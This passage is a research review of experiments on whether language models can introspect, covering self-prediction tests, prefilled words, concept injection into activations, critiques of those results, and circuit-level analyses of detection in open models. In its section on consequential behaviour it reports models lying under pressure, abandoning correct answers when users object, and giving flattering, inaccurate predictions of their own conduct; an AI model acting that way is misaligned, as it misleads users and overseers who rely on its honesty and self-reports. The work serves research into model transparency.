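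Self-simulation would also explain where the method fails. Even trained models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked about the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a response. A model can work out one word in a single forward pass, but not a whole story. In a further test, models predicted whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5% of the time, but GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, predicted it slightly better, at 76.5%.

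According to *Can LLMs Introspect?*, a model that simulates itself has privileged access but needs no second-order representation of its states. It also learns only what it would answer, not how it would reach the answer. A model could do the sum 36 + 59 to predict correctly that it would answer 95, and still say that it had carried the one even if it hadn't.

Song and colleagues also object that Binder's team didn't control for how similar the models were. A model very similar to Llama, given the same prompt, would probably also arrive at "Fuji" and might predict Llama's behavior as well as Llama does. That would weaken the claim that Llama has information nobody else can get, but Llama's prediction would still depend on its own processing.

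### How far self-prediction reaches

*Me, Myself, and π* looks for this ability in models without special training. It writes a model's *policy* as π(a|s), the probability the model gives to each next word *a* after a text *s*. A model has "policy introspection" if it can directly and accurately compute some property of its policy, such as the second word it would write, without first writing the response. "Mechanistic introspection" also covers properties of the model's weights and activations, such as how it adds numbers. The paper did not test mechanistic introspection.

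The benchmark asked models to predict a word early in their own response, predict the decision they would reach after reasoning about an ethical dilemma, identify which wording of a prompt had produced a text, and guess a secret word from clues they had written. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). But the other models had not been trained on the target's behaviour, so they had much less information than GPT-4o had when it predicted Llama.

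The dilemmas are the most interesting task because the decision comes after long reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions of its eventual decision were closer to that decision than its immediate answers were. But this may be because being told to expect careful reasoning leads a model to consider the dilemma more carefully, not because the model can predict itself. The paper's analysis of Qwen3-32B is consistent with this explanation. Asking for a prediction spread the model's attention over more of the text, and transferring that attention pattern to a run without the request accounted for 23.9% of the shift in its answer.

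In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested more consequential behaviour, such as lying under pressure or abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. They asked models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, to estimate how often they would do these things in various situations, then compared the answers with measured rates. The correlation was only 0.04 when the model was given a general description of the situation, and 0.24 when it saw the exact test questions.

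The same questions about "capable AI agents in general" gave a correlation of 0.28. Other models' answers about themselves gave a higher one still, 0.35. The models could therefore predict how AI assistants behave to some extent, but asking about "you" made the answers more flattering without making them more accurate. It lowered the predicted rates of harmful behaviour by 15 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, said for every subject that it would never give in to pushback on the questions.

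Training doesn't always produce an advantage either. When Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations by models from different families did, even when those models were stronger. Every comparison was with a different family, so this result has the same problem with similarity as Binder's.

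### Words put in a model's mouth

Researchers can also ask a model whether it meant to write something that appears in its earlier output. Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and filled in the model's reply with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually said the word was an accident.

A model could tell whether a filled-in word was its own by rereading the sentence and working out afresh what it would have said, or by checking what its activations had been predicting before the reply. To distinguish between these, Lindsey repeated the test and added a vector for "bread" to the activations on the sentence, before the filled-in word. The text was unchanged, but Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often, and sometimes invented a reason why bread had come to mind.

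Two controls make this more convincing. Across 50 combinations of sentence and word, Lindsey did not get the same effect with a vector for a different word, or with the matching vector added after the reply, during his question. So the model's answer depended on which concept was active and when. The effect was strongest when the vector was added slightly over halfway up the network. Adding it about two-thirds of the way up, at the layer where Opus 4.1 was best at noticing injected concepts, had no effect, so the two abilities probably use different mechanisms.

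When the model accepted "bread", its statement was grounded in its earlier activations but false, because Lindsey had chosen the word. The activations also may not have represented an intention. The vector may have made the sentence seem to be about bread, so the word looked like a reasonable reply. Lindsey checked that models could still copy out the sentence correctly, which shows that the vector hadn't overwritten the text but doesn't rule out this explanation.

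G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, ran a similar test with activations from ordinary prompts. They asked Llama 3.1 70B to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but wrote the first words of its reply themselves: "Haggis is". When asked afterwards, the model correctly reported that someone else had written the beginning. They then replaced the stored attention results for the user's request with those from a request to describe haggis. Before the swap, the model gave a 56–99% probability, across five topics, that someone else had started its reply. After the swap, this probability fell below 1% for four topics and to 16% for the fifth.

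The swap also worked in reverse. When the model had freely chosen a food, changing the stored request to one about haggis could lead it to disown its answer. This worked even when the team made the change after the answer was complete, just before the model gave its verdict, so the model evidently uses the earlier results when someone asks about its answer.

However, the stored results contain the request as well as any plan the model had formed. If the stored request is for haggis, an answer about haggis matches it, and nothing indicates that someone else chose the answer, whatever the model had planned to write. The unmodified case is better evidence of a plan, because haggis is also a good answer to a request for any food, so the request alone doesn't show that someone else chose it.

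The same study found that models also recognise their own writing in a way that does not affect their statements about it. A model predicts the next token more confidently when it reads its own text than when it reads another model's. Surprising tokens make it less confident, and the study found directions in the activations that control this. Applying only the part of the haggis swap that lay along the directions for surprise and confidence did not change the model's verdict, while applying the rest reproduced the whole effect. As with grammar, the model's probabilities and its statements about its writing depended on different information.

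Models can also miss text that someone else has inserted. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), when inserted text went against Claude Opus 4.5's preferences, the model flagged it in 9–35% of cases, with no false alarms. Often it went back to its usual answer without mentioning that the text wasn't its own. Whether it flagged the text depended mainly on the writing style, which an outside reader could also judge.

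### Why the results can all hold

These experiments tested different states, and only some of them trained the models first:

| What the model had to state | Training on such questions | Compared with | Advantage on itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which sentence or word is better (Song and colleagues) | None | Other models' probabilities | None after adjusting for similarity |
| A property of a short answer (Binder and colleagues) | Yes | A model trained on the same facts | 13–17 points for Llama and GPT-4o |
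| The effect of editing a prompt (Karvonen and colleagues) | Yes | A model trained on the same data | None |
| Short answers and eventual decisions (*Me, Myself, and π*) | None | Models without data on the target | Positive on average |
| How often it would misbehave (Blandfort and Pawar) | None | The same question about AI in general | None |

A model can predict its own short answer by computing it. If what Lindsey changed was an intention to say a certain word, that intention is already in the activations, where attention can retrieve it. A model's grammar is harder to access because it consists of tendencies that apply across many sentences. Even to report which sentence in a single pair it prefers, the model would have to compare the probabilities of two whole sentences, which writing ordinary text doesn't require.

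Training in self-prediction also matters. Song's models had none, and they showed no advantage even at choosing between two next words, which should be easy for a model that can simulate itself. Binder's models also did poorly before this training. They may already have had the information without using it to answer questions about themselves.

Researchers could combine the two approaches by training a model to state which sentence in a pair it would be more likely to write, then fine-tuning it on ordinary text until it preferred "the keys to the cabinet is". If the model then said it was more likely to write that version, but still called it ungrammatical, its statements about its own usage would reflect its own grammar rather than the rules of English.

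## Can a model notice and name a change made to its internal state?

In concept injection, the experimenter adds a known concept to the model's internal state at a known layer and word, and can then check the model's report against it. A model's statements about grammar are harder to check because it is unclear which internal state they should match.

### The protocol

Lindsey began with 50 randomly chosen words. For each word *w*, he asked a Claude model to "Tell me about" it, recorded the activations just before the reply, and subtracted the average for other words:

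v<sub>w</sub> = a<sub>w</sub> − mean(a<sub>other words</sub>)

The test is a short conversation in which a researcher tells the model that he can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half the trials. The model's reply is "Ok." The researcher then asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. On an injection trial, Lindsey added the vector, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the residual stream at one layer, from the line break before the question until the end of the model's answer. He repeated this at layers throughout the network and at several strengths.

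Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers. An answer counted as a success if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. The order matters because a model could infer the injection from its own words. This could have happened in one trial with a late injection, where the model denied noticing anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd, and only then reported an injection.

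Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best setting, with the vector injected about two-thirds of the way up the network. Opus 4.1's success rate fell sharply at other layers. None of the publicly released Claude models reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. Zero in 100 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, which is still far below 20%.

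The model failed in most trials. It usually failed to detect weak injections. Sometimes it denied an injection in words that the injection had clearly influenced, as in "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." With strong injections it stopped addressing the question. For example, a vector for vegetables produced the remark that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". The model did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

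Success also depended on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injecting a concept raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of 50 answers showed any sign of the concept.

### Why the "yes" matters more than the name

Morris and Plunkett pointed out that adding a concept's vector can directly make a model name the concept, but gives the model no obvious reason to say that someone has tampered with it. Naming the concept is therefore weak evidence that the model noticed the change, especially in Lindsey's protocol, where the vector is still being added while the model answers.

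The model might say "yes" only because the vector makes it more likely to answer "yes" to any question, or less sure of any "no". To test this, Lindsey added the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no", and the number of "yes" answers did not rise. With the reworded prompt that let the model talk about any concept, it still detected 18% of injections over 50 trials.

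Random vectors were much less effective. Opus 4.1 noticed none until they were as long as a concept vector at four times the usual strength, and then it noticed nine in 100. Evidently a large disturbance is not enough for detection, at least in this model. Critics have since questioned whether these checks were sensitive enough, whether the name the model gives the change means anything, and what the model detects.

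### A push towards "yes"

*Introspection or entropy?*, a post on LessWrong, argues that counting answers can hide a push towards "yes". The relevant quantity is the gap between the network's scores for the two answers:

g = z<sub>YES</sub> − z<sub>NO</sub>

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gap is −10 for "Is the Earth flat?" and −3 for the question about injected thoughts, and that injection adds 4 to both. The probability of "yes" rises from 0.005% to 0.2% for the flat Earth question, a change too small to notice by counting answers, and from 5% to 73% for the question about injected thoughts. The model would seem to have detected something, even though injection shifted both gaps by the same amount.

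The post's author tested 14 open models from five families, with 50 concepts, seven depths and five strengths, and compared the change in the gap for the two kinds of question:

score = Δg(detection) − Δg(factual)

A model that detects injections should have a clearly positive score. The average was 0.013, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Individual models' scores ranged from +4.14 for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters to −2.83 for one with 32 billion.

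The gap's starting value predicted the change best. Injection tended to pull large gaps towards zero, as if the model had become less sure of the answer it would otherwise have given. To test this, the author reversed the questions, asking "Was this a control trial?" and "Is the Earth round?" If injection only reduces confidence, it should now push the model towards "no". Several models moved towards "no" on the Earth question, but others did not. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model became more likely to say that it was in a control trial when it was not. Across all the questions, the starting gap still predicted most of the shift.

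The author also injected one concept and asked about another, for example injecting "masquerades" and asking "Did you detect an injected thought about oceans?" None of the 14 models shifted significantly further towards "yes" when the injected concept matched the one in the question than when it didn't.

These results show that a "yes" from an open model needs a better control than a count of answers to easy questions, but they don't fully explain detection. Shrinking the gap between "yes" and "no" can raise "yes" to even odds at most, so it can't explain a model becoming confident of an injection. The mismatch test also tests naming more than detection. A model that detected a disturbance without identifying it, and had just read that the researcher might have injected "oceans", could reasonably say "yes" in both conditions.

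In the comments, a member of Pearson-Vogel's team objected that the author had kept applying the vector while the models answered. Steering adds a lot of noise along with the concept, and this noise could itself have changed the scores for "yes" and "no". The objection applies equally to Lindsey's protocol.

### Apples

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald repeated Lindsey's experiment on two of the largest open models, using his 50 concepts and 771 others. They argue that the models detect that something has happened without being able to identify it. The detection and naming percentages are shares of coherent answers, at whichever layer gave the highest rate.

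| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an injected thought | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms without injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Wrong names that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

Qwen guessed "apple" in 3,542 of its 4,733 wrong answers. "Apple" seems to be its default example of a word, since it gives "apple" a probability of 97% when told to "Name a word." Llama doesn't favor "apple" in ordinary conversation, but "apple" was its most common wrong guess too. Lindsey found a similar pattern in a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals, which most often named "apple" and "elephant" when it reported thoughts that nobody had injected.

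Even excluding guesses of "apple", the wrong guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. Lederman and Mahowald argue that a model with some access to the injected concept should make wrong guesses that are at least related to it. Their grading weakens this argument, because they told the grading model to accept anything in "the same semantic neighborhood" as correct. Close guesses therefore counted as correct, which left only unrelated ones to count as wrong. But even with those close guesses included, the rate of correct naming never reached 14%, so the models clearly had little access to the injected concepts.

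Better evidence comes from experiments that affected naming and detection differently. In one, the researchers replaced the model's "Ok." with the word for the injected concept, so it appeared to have said "Bread." for no reason. This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4. It caused no false alarms when there was no injection, so the models weren't simply reacting to the odd word in the transcript.

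In another, they stopped adding the vector at the end of the user's question. Qwen's detection hardly changed, but it mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was in the middle or later layers. This partly answers the worry about noise, because the vector was no longer disturbing the network as it wrote. It also suggests that Qwen often named the concept correctly in the original protocol because the vector was still influencing the answer.

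The timing of Qwen's guesses fits this account. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into its answers. Correct guesses came later, after about 15 words when the vector was injected at the earliest of the four layers tested and about 43 words at the latest. The model apparently reports an injection, then either names a default word immediately or keeps writing until the vector leads it to the right one.

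Lederman and Mahowald's other controls make the evidence for detection itself look weaker. Injection had little effect on most of 20 plain questions with the answer "no", although it did lead Qwen to claim a special interest in fruits 22.7% of the time. It had more effect on questions that copied the experiment's wording. At one of the better settings, Qwen reported feeling that it had hands in 29% of trials, after the researcher said he could switch that feeling on. Asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, it said yes in 16.3% of coherent trials, but never without an injection. Its detection rates at comparable settings were higher, between 30% and 60%, so only part of the effect remains after subtracting these absurd answers.

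They also showed the altered model a transcript of the experiment and asked whether the other model in it had received an injection. At many layers, it said yes as often as it did about itself. At some early layers, it said yes much less often about the other model, and in an earlier version of the paper they took this as evidence that models have direct access to their own states. They later withdrew that interpretation. When they put the question about the model itself into an equally long transcript, the model also said yes less often, so prompt length could explain the difference. When they asked about the other model in a shorter prompt, the gap shrank but often did not disappear.

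Lederman and Mahowald still conclude that the models can introspect. They compare the models to people in psychology studies who notice that something has affected them and then make up an explanation. On this account, the model's "yes" is partly grounded in the change to its internal state, and the concept it names is either a guess or a side effect of steering. It is unclear whether the same is true of Claude, because Lindsey kept the vector on throughout the answer, so his experiment couldn't distinguish recognising a concept from being pushed to say it.

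### When the disturbance is in the prompt

Even if the "yes" depends on something unusual in the model's state, a strange prompt can make the state unusual, just as an injection does. Lindsey's trials had either an injection or nothing unusual, so "someone altered my activations" and "something is odd" were either both true or both false in every trial.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel separated the two by adding trials that left the activations unchanged but used a misleading prompt. The prompt told the model to be obsessed with a concept, in about 20 wordings such as "The answer to everything is {}", with the concept in place of the braces. When the model could answer only "injection" or "no injection", the correct answer in these trials was "no injection".

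Four of the five open models tested frequently reported injections on the trials with misleading prompts. Gemma-3-27B did so on 48.5% of these trials, but it reported injections on only 10.9% of the trials with real injections and on none of the ordinary trials. The fifth model, Qwen2.5-72B, almost never reported an injection on any trial.

The researchers then offered a third answer, prompt manipulation, and told the models that each kind of trial was equally common. In one version of the test, Llama 3.1 70B answered like this:

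| What actually happened | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Misleading prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

The model noticed most injections, answering "nothing" on only 21.5% of those trials. But it named the prompt as the cause almost as often as it named an injection. Singh and colleagues conclude that such reports may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity. They do not claim that the models lack introspection, and they think training could probably teach a model to tell whether the prompt or an injection is the cause.

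In the bottom row of the table, the model identified the misleading instructions as a prompt manipulation only 27.7% of the time, although they were in plain view at the start of the prompt and it needed no access to its activations to spot them. It may therefore be bad at the task for reasons unrelated to introspection. The injections may also have differed from Lindsey's in an important way. In the main version of the test, Llama 3.1 70B detected injections best when the vector was added at layer 2 of 80, whereas Claude did best when it was added two-thirds of the way through its layers. Rubin and colleagues' probe on an untrained network suggests that early injections leave obvious traces in later tokens whatever a model has learned.

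Claude can keep an injected concept separate from its input in at least one sense. Lindsey gave models a sentence to read, injected an unrelated concept over its words, and asked either what word they were thinking about or what the sentence said. At moderate strengths, Opus 4.1 could often name the concept and copy the sentence exactly, so it wasn't reading the concept as part of the text. All the Claude models performed well above chance, though removing "Answer immediately" from the prompt made the Opus models much worse. The experiment doesn't test whether the model knows that the concept came from a researcher's intervention.

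Zou and colleagues think detecting an internal anomaly can still be introspection. Singh and colleagues concede that a genuine internal monitor might register what a state contains but not where it came from, but they see no evidence that these reports track interventions specifically.

A model's report of an injection can depend on its internal state even if the model cannot identify the cause of the change in its activations. In that case, the internal state supports only the claim that something is unusual. Any further claim that a researcher planted a thought may come from the prompt.

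### An injection that is over before the question

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested the attention route in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They removed the vector before the question to avoid the problem of continuing influence. They read the probability of "yes" directly from the network, because detecting very small changes by sampling answers would have required a huge number of trials.

With a plain description of the experiment in the prompt, injection raised the average probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%, so anyone sampling answers would have concluded that the model noticed nothing. The team then added the explanatory document about the paths information can take through the network and the summary of Lindsey's paper. With these, the average probability of "yes" was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. If these averages are treated as false-alarm and hit rates, d′, which measures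 sensitivity separately from a general readiness to say yes, rises from about 0.1 to about 2.2, so the added text didn't just make the model more inclined to say yes.

Random noise of the same size had almost no effect, and neither did injection on questions with clear answers. But injection shifted answers to questions the model was prone to get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. Answers to the question about injection shifted more with the explanatory document, by 39.1 points, but in several other conditions they shifted less than answers to the confusing questions. Some of the effect could therefore come from injection shifting answers the model is already unsure of, much as *Introspection or entropy?* suggests.

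The team tried 24 combinations of wording and background text, and the results were hard to predict. They scored each by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy with and without an injection, so guessing gives 50%. The accurate description without a document scored 50.1%. A vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" scored 68% without any document and 84% with meaningless filler text. An inaccurate description, in which the researchers claimed to have retrained the weights, also scored 84% with the explanatory document. Like Llama in Singh and colleagues' test, the model could respond to a change without identifying the kind of change.

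The vague question's success also has an ordinary explanation, which Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge. If traces of "death" remain in the stored results, "death" may well be salient, and the model can report this without detecting that anyone put it there.

They also tested naming in a way that did not reward the model for blurting out the concept. The model saw a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and had to answer with a digit. They measured how much its choice *g* revealed about the injected concept *c* using mutual information:

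I = Σ p(c, g) · log<sub>2</sub> [ p(c, g) / (p(c) p(g)) ]

This measure is zero if the model's choices are unrelated to the injections and log<sub>2</sub> 9, or about 3.17 bits, if the model always chooses correctly. With the accurate description, it was 0.61 bits without a document and 1.05 bits with the explanatory document. The highest value for any prompt was 1.66 bits. With that prompt, the model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time, "death" 89% and "truth" 86%, but never identified "cats" or "bread".

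These results count against the strongest version of the claim that models have no information about the content, because the vector was no longer present and the digit was connected to the concept only through the list. Lederman and Mahowald reply that information about a concept can persist in the stored results and influence a choice without the model identifying it as injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit, and their own data support it, since detection was no better than chance with the prompt that gave the best naming. Across the 24 prompts, better detection was correlated with better naming in the 32-billion-parameter model (r = 0.68), but they found no significant correlation in two larger models.

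To find where the signal was, the team used the logit lens, which reads each layer as if it were the last. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped steeply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald found the same pattern in their larger models. On trials where the model denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than on trials without an injection, and it fell again near the output. On unrelated questions, injection mostly lowered the ratio.

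The network therefore seems to carry a signal about the injection that often doesn't reach the answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that post-training may have taught the model to deny such changes, that pre-training may have included little text in which an AI reports its inner states, or that the model answers "no" by default when a question is strange. They did not test these explanations or identify the components responsible. None of the base models Lindsey tried could tell injection trials from ordinary ones, so post-training may both teach a model to deny changes and make its reports selective.

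The team's smaller tests on two other models show that generalising from one prompt is risky. Adding the explanatory document to the accurate description raised Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy to 88.6% but lowered Llama 3.3 70B's from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection in Singh and colleagues' tests, but in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' setup it scored 55% with no document and between 79% and 94% with any of the documents, including the one about gardening. A model's failure to detect injections under one wording is therefore poor evidence that it cannot detect them.

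### Replications, and the models outsiders can't open

By the end of 2026, experiments had produced conflicting results. In *LLM Introspection*, published on 4 December, Shiller (2026) reruns the existing experiments on a wide range of models. He also examines the relationship between accurate reports and models' tendency to deny having mental states, and tests how much of the evidence can be explained without assuming introspection.

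Shiller calls the results "fairly messy". He finds that complicating factors can explain much of what looks like access to internal states and generally weaken the case for introspection, though he does not think the matter is settled.

His conclusion rests partly on the assumption that current training methods shouldn't be expected to produce introspection, so an ordinary explanation should be preferred if it covers the same facts. Someone who thinks that training on a model's own reasoning would naturally produce some self-monitoring could find the same messy results less discouraging. But either way, if an open model can show frequent detection and no false alarms for ordinary reasons, the same pattern in Claude is not enough to show that Claude is different.

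The best candidates for introspection are closed models. Anyone can ask Claude whether it notices an injected thought, but injecting one requires access to its activations, which Anthropic doesn't give to the public. Singh and colleagues say this is why they couldn't replicate Lindsey's experiment directly. For the same reason, outsiders can't turn the vector off before Claude answers, compare its scores for "yes" and "no" on unrelated questions, ask it about another model while its own activations are altered, or check whether a signal fades in its last layers. Success on 20% of trials might reflect an ability that smaller models lack, or the same mixture of detection, suggestion and steering that researchers have found in them. Shiller argues that researchers with access to closed models now need to show that these models differ from smaller ones.

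## Which internal components carry a detected change into the answer?

Researchers outside Anthropic can't inject concepts into Claude, but they can inject one into a smaller model and trace it from layer to layer until it affects the answer. Two teams did this in 2026 and found the most concrete candidates so far for a mechanism that makes a model's report depend on its internal state, though they disagree about which parts of the network matter.

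Lindsey had already sketched a simple version of such a mechanism. A single layer could detect unusual activations with one neuron for each direction in which they might deviate from a fixed baseline. A real model would need something more sophisticated, because normal activations depend on the prompt.

### Evidence carriers and gates

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the mechanism in Gemma3-27B, an open Google model with 62 layers. They followed Lindsey's protocol with 500 concepts, adding each concept's vector at layer 37. The model reported an injected thought on about 38% of trials, but the rate varied heavily by concept, from every trial for garlic to none for silk. It raised no false alarms when the researchers numbered the trials from one to ten, but announcing "Trial 30" reliably made it report a thought about apples.

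Besides attention, each layer has a part called an MLP, which processes each position separately. The team replaced the output of one part at a time with its average output when nothing was injected. Replacing the output of the MLP in layer 45 had the largest effect, lowering detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. Replacing the output of a whole layer's attention made little difference.

To see what the MLPs were doing, the team replaced them with trained substitutes built from features, much as researchers did to trace Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition. They scored each feature by how far it pushed the answer towards "Yes" or "No":

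score = a · w · (u<sub>Yes</sub> − u<sub>No</sub>)

Here *a* is the feature's activation, *w* is the direction it adds to the residual stream, and the two *u* vectors are the directions that raise the scores of "Yes" and "No". The team called the 200 features with the most negative scores *gates*. Gates tend to be most active without an injection and to become inactive as the injection gets stronger. In ordinary text, the top-ranked gate, in layer 45, activates on words that lead up to an emphatic "no", as in "oh no" or "can't say no".

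This suggests that the model answers "No" by default and that an injection has to switch this default off. To test this, Macar and colleagues took runs with an injection and reset the gates to their values without one. They call this ablation, although it turns the gates back on. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they instead gave the gates their injected values in runs without an injection, the model claimed to detect a thought up to 25.1% of the time. Resetting the 200 features that most strongly promote "Yes" had no clear effect.

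The gates matter much less for naming the concept. When the team began the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, the model named the right concept 57.7% of the time, and 46.2% of the time with the gates reset. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that models can detect an injection without identifying it.

Macar and colleagues attribute the gates' lower activation during an injection to *evidence carriers*, features whose activation rises with the strength of the injection and whose output tends to suppress the gates. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and they are most common in the layers just above the injection. Some respond to many concepts, while others are specific to a concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds when the injected concept is granite.

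No small group of evidence carriers matters much by itself. Resetting 441,000 of them lowered detection from 38.6% to 13.8%, but this result is less informative than the one from resetting 200 gates. Those carriers make up about 7% of all the features in the layers above the injection, so resetting them probably erases much of the injection's effect on the network. The team got better evidence by resetting the top gate's carriers, which roughly doubled that gate's activation.

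### Following "bread" through the network

Gemma noticed an injection of "bread" on 91% of trials. To trace its route, Macar and colleagues calculated how much of the injection's effect on the answer each feature accounted for:

importance = (1/ΔL) ∫ (∂L/∂a) · (∂a/∂s) ds

*L* is a measure of the answer, such as the gap between the scores for "Yes" and "No", and ΔL is how much the injection changes it. The first term in the integral is how much *L* changes with the feature, and the second is how much the feature changes with the injection strength *s*. The integral adds up their product as *s* rises from zero. A feature that reacts strongly to bread but has no influence on the answer gets a score near zero.

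At layer 37, the vector activates some features related to food and others unrelated to it. These feed evidence carriers in the next few layers. One carrier in layer 41 responds to interjections and informal phrases, and also when the concept is "trees" or "constellations". The routes converge on the top gate in layer 45. As that gate becomes less active, the push towards "No" weakens, and the model can answer that it detects something.

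The model never reported detecting "monuments". The evidence carriers still suppressed the top gate for that concept, but less than for concepts the model did report. A weak injection signal can therefore affect what the model writes without changing its answer. With "irony", for example, the model denied detecting anything but described its situation as "a tricky concept". However, the top gate's activation explains only about 5% of the variation in detection (correlation −0.23).

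### More than a push towards "yes"

Some concept vectors might simply happen to point in a direction that makes a model agree with whatever it is asked. To test this, Macar and colleagues divided the concepts into those the model detected at least 32% of the time and those it detected less often. They took the direction *d* that separates the averages of the two groups and split each vector into a part along *d* and a remainder *r*:

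v = (v · d) d + r

If only *d* mattered, exchanging the parts along *d* between the groups should exchange their detection rates, and exchanging the remainders should do nothing. In fact, both exchanges had similar effects:

| Concepts | Original vector | Part along *d* exchanged | Remainder exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often detected | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Seldom detected | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

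The team also injected the difference between two concepts, first as A − B and then as B − A. If the model's answer depended on a single direction, at most one of these opposite vectors could trigger a report. For pairs of often-detected concepts, both vectors triggered reports 23.3% of the time. Longer vectors were not easier to detect, which counts against the idea that the model simply reports tampering whenever the disturbance is large enough.

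These results rule out a single "yes" direction, but an injection might still change the answer by making the model less confident in its default answer. In the earlier tests of 14 open models, injections often seemed to have this effect, whatever the default answer was, and two opposite disturbances could both have it. The circuit in Gemma does weaken a default answer, through gates that respond to "no" in many kinds of text. But a loss of confidence alone couldn't make Gemma detect garlic every time. A useful control would be to inject a concept while asking an unrelated question whose answer is "no", and check whether the same gates become less active.

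Testing the gates with an odd prompt and no injection would also help. *Can LLMs Introspect?* used the same Gemma model and found that it reported injections more often after misleading prompts than after real injections. If those prompts quiet the gates too, the circuit detects that something is unusual but doesn't distinguish a change to the activations from strange text. The paper calls Macar and colleagues' work a first step towards evidence of an internal process that monitors states and that researchers can separate from the processing it monitors.

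### What preference training adds

Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought about as often without an injection (42.3% of trials) as with one (about 40%).

To find out which stage of training changes this, Macar and colleagues turned to OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers publish a copy of the model from each stage. After pre-training comes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers. The next stage is preference training. The model gets two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and training makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The method OLmo's developers used, direct preference optimization, reduces this loss:

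L = −log σ( β [ log(π(y<sub>w</sub>) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y<sub>w</sub>)) − log(π(y<sub>l</sub>) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y<sub>l</sub>)) ] )

The better answer is *y*<sub>w</sub> and the worse one is *y*<sub>l</sub>. π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability assigned by a frozen copy from before this stage. σ turns the bracketed expression into a number between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to the difference. Unlike imitation, a preference pair shows a model what to avoid as well as what to write.

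OLMo began to distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one only after preference training. To test whether the comparison between answers caused this, the team ran their own training on the supervised version with 5,000 pairs, changing one thing at a time. The table gives the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, so a model that answers the same way with or without an injection scores zero.

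| Training | Detection minus false alarms, in points |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | −11.5 |
| Further imitation of the better answers | −13.5 |
| Preference training | +14.4 |
| Preference training with "better" and "worse" assigned at random | +0.6 |
| Preference training with the labels reversed | −21.8 |
| Preference training on the base model, without supervised fine-tuning | +8.4 |

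Pairs about mathematics alone, code alone or other languages alone all had some effect, even though these topics aren't about anything like injected thoughts. So the ability can arise as a by-product of training a model to give better answers in general.

Macar and colleagues don't know why this happens. Preference training may mainly teach the model a dependable default "No", which an injection can interrupt. OLMo's false alarms fell to about zero at this stage, and Gemma's top gate responds to injections much more weakly in the base model than in the finished one. Naming improved far less, with the share of injections that OLMo both detected and named rising from 4.6% after further imitation training to 7.0% after preference training. The team also couldn't reproduce the full effect in Gemma. Their best preference-trained version of its base model scored +4.6, compared with +38.2 for the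 version Google released.

A base model can report some injections without any post-training. The OLMo model that usually found the altered sentence in Rubin and colleagues' experiment was a base model, and it learned to do this gradually during pre-training. After 8.4 billion tokens, a simple classifier could find the altered sentence from the model's activations 98.3% of the time, but the model's own answers were still no better than chance.

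The two results are compatible because Rubin and colleagues' model had to choose a sentence and couldn't answer that nothing had changed. A base model can evidently learn to use the traces of an injection to locate it, while preference training helps it judge whether there was an injection at all without constantly reporting ones that didn't happen.

Post-training can also suppress reports. When Macar and colleagues weakened Gemma's trained tendency to refuse requests, the model reported many more injections, and false alarms rose by less. The gates behaved much as before, so they don't seem to be part of the model's refusal mechanism.

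### One vector that makes reports more frequent

Fonseca Rivera and Africa had already shown that fine-tuning can make a model good at detecting injections, but fine-tuning changes many weights and could create a new detector. Macar and colleagues made a much smaller change by training a single vector of 5,376 numbers and adding it to the output of one MLP on every run, with or without an injection. The training examples covered 400 concepts, with short target answers that either named the injected word or denied an injection.

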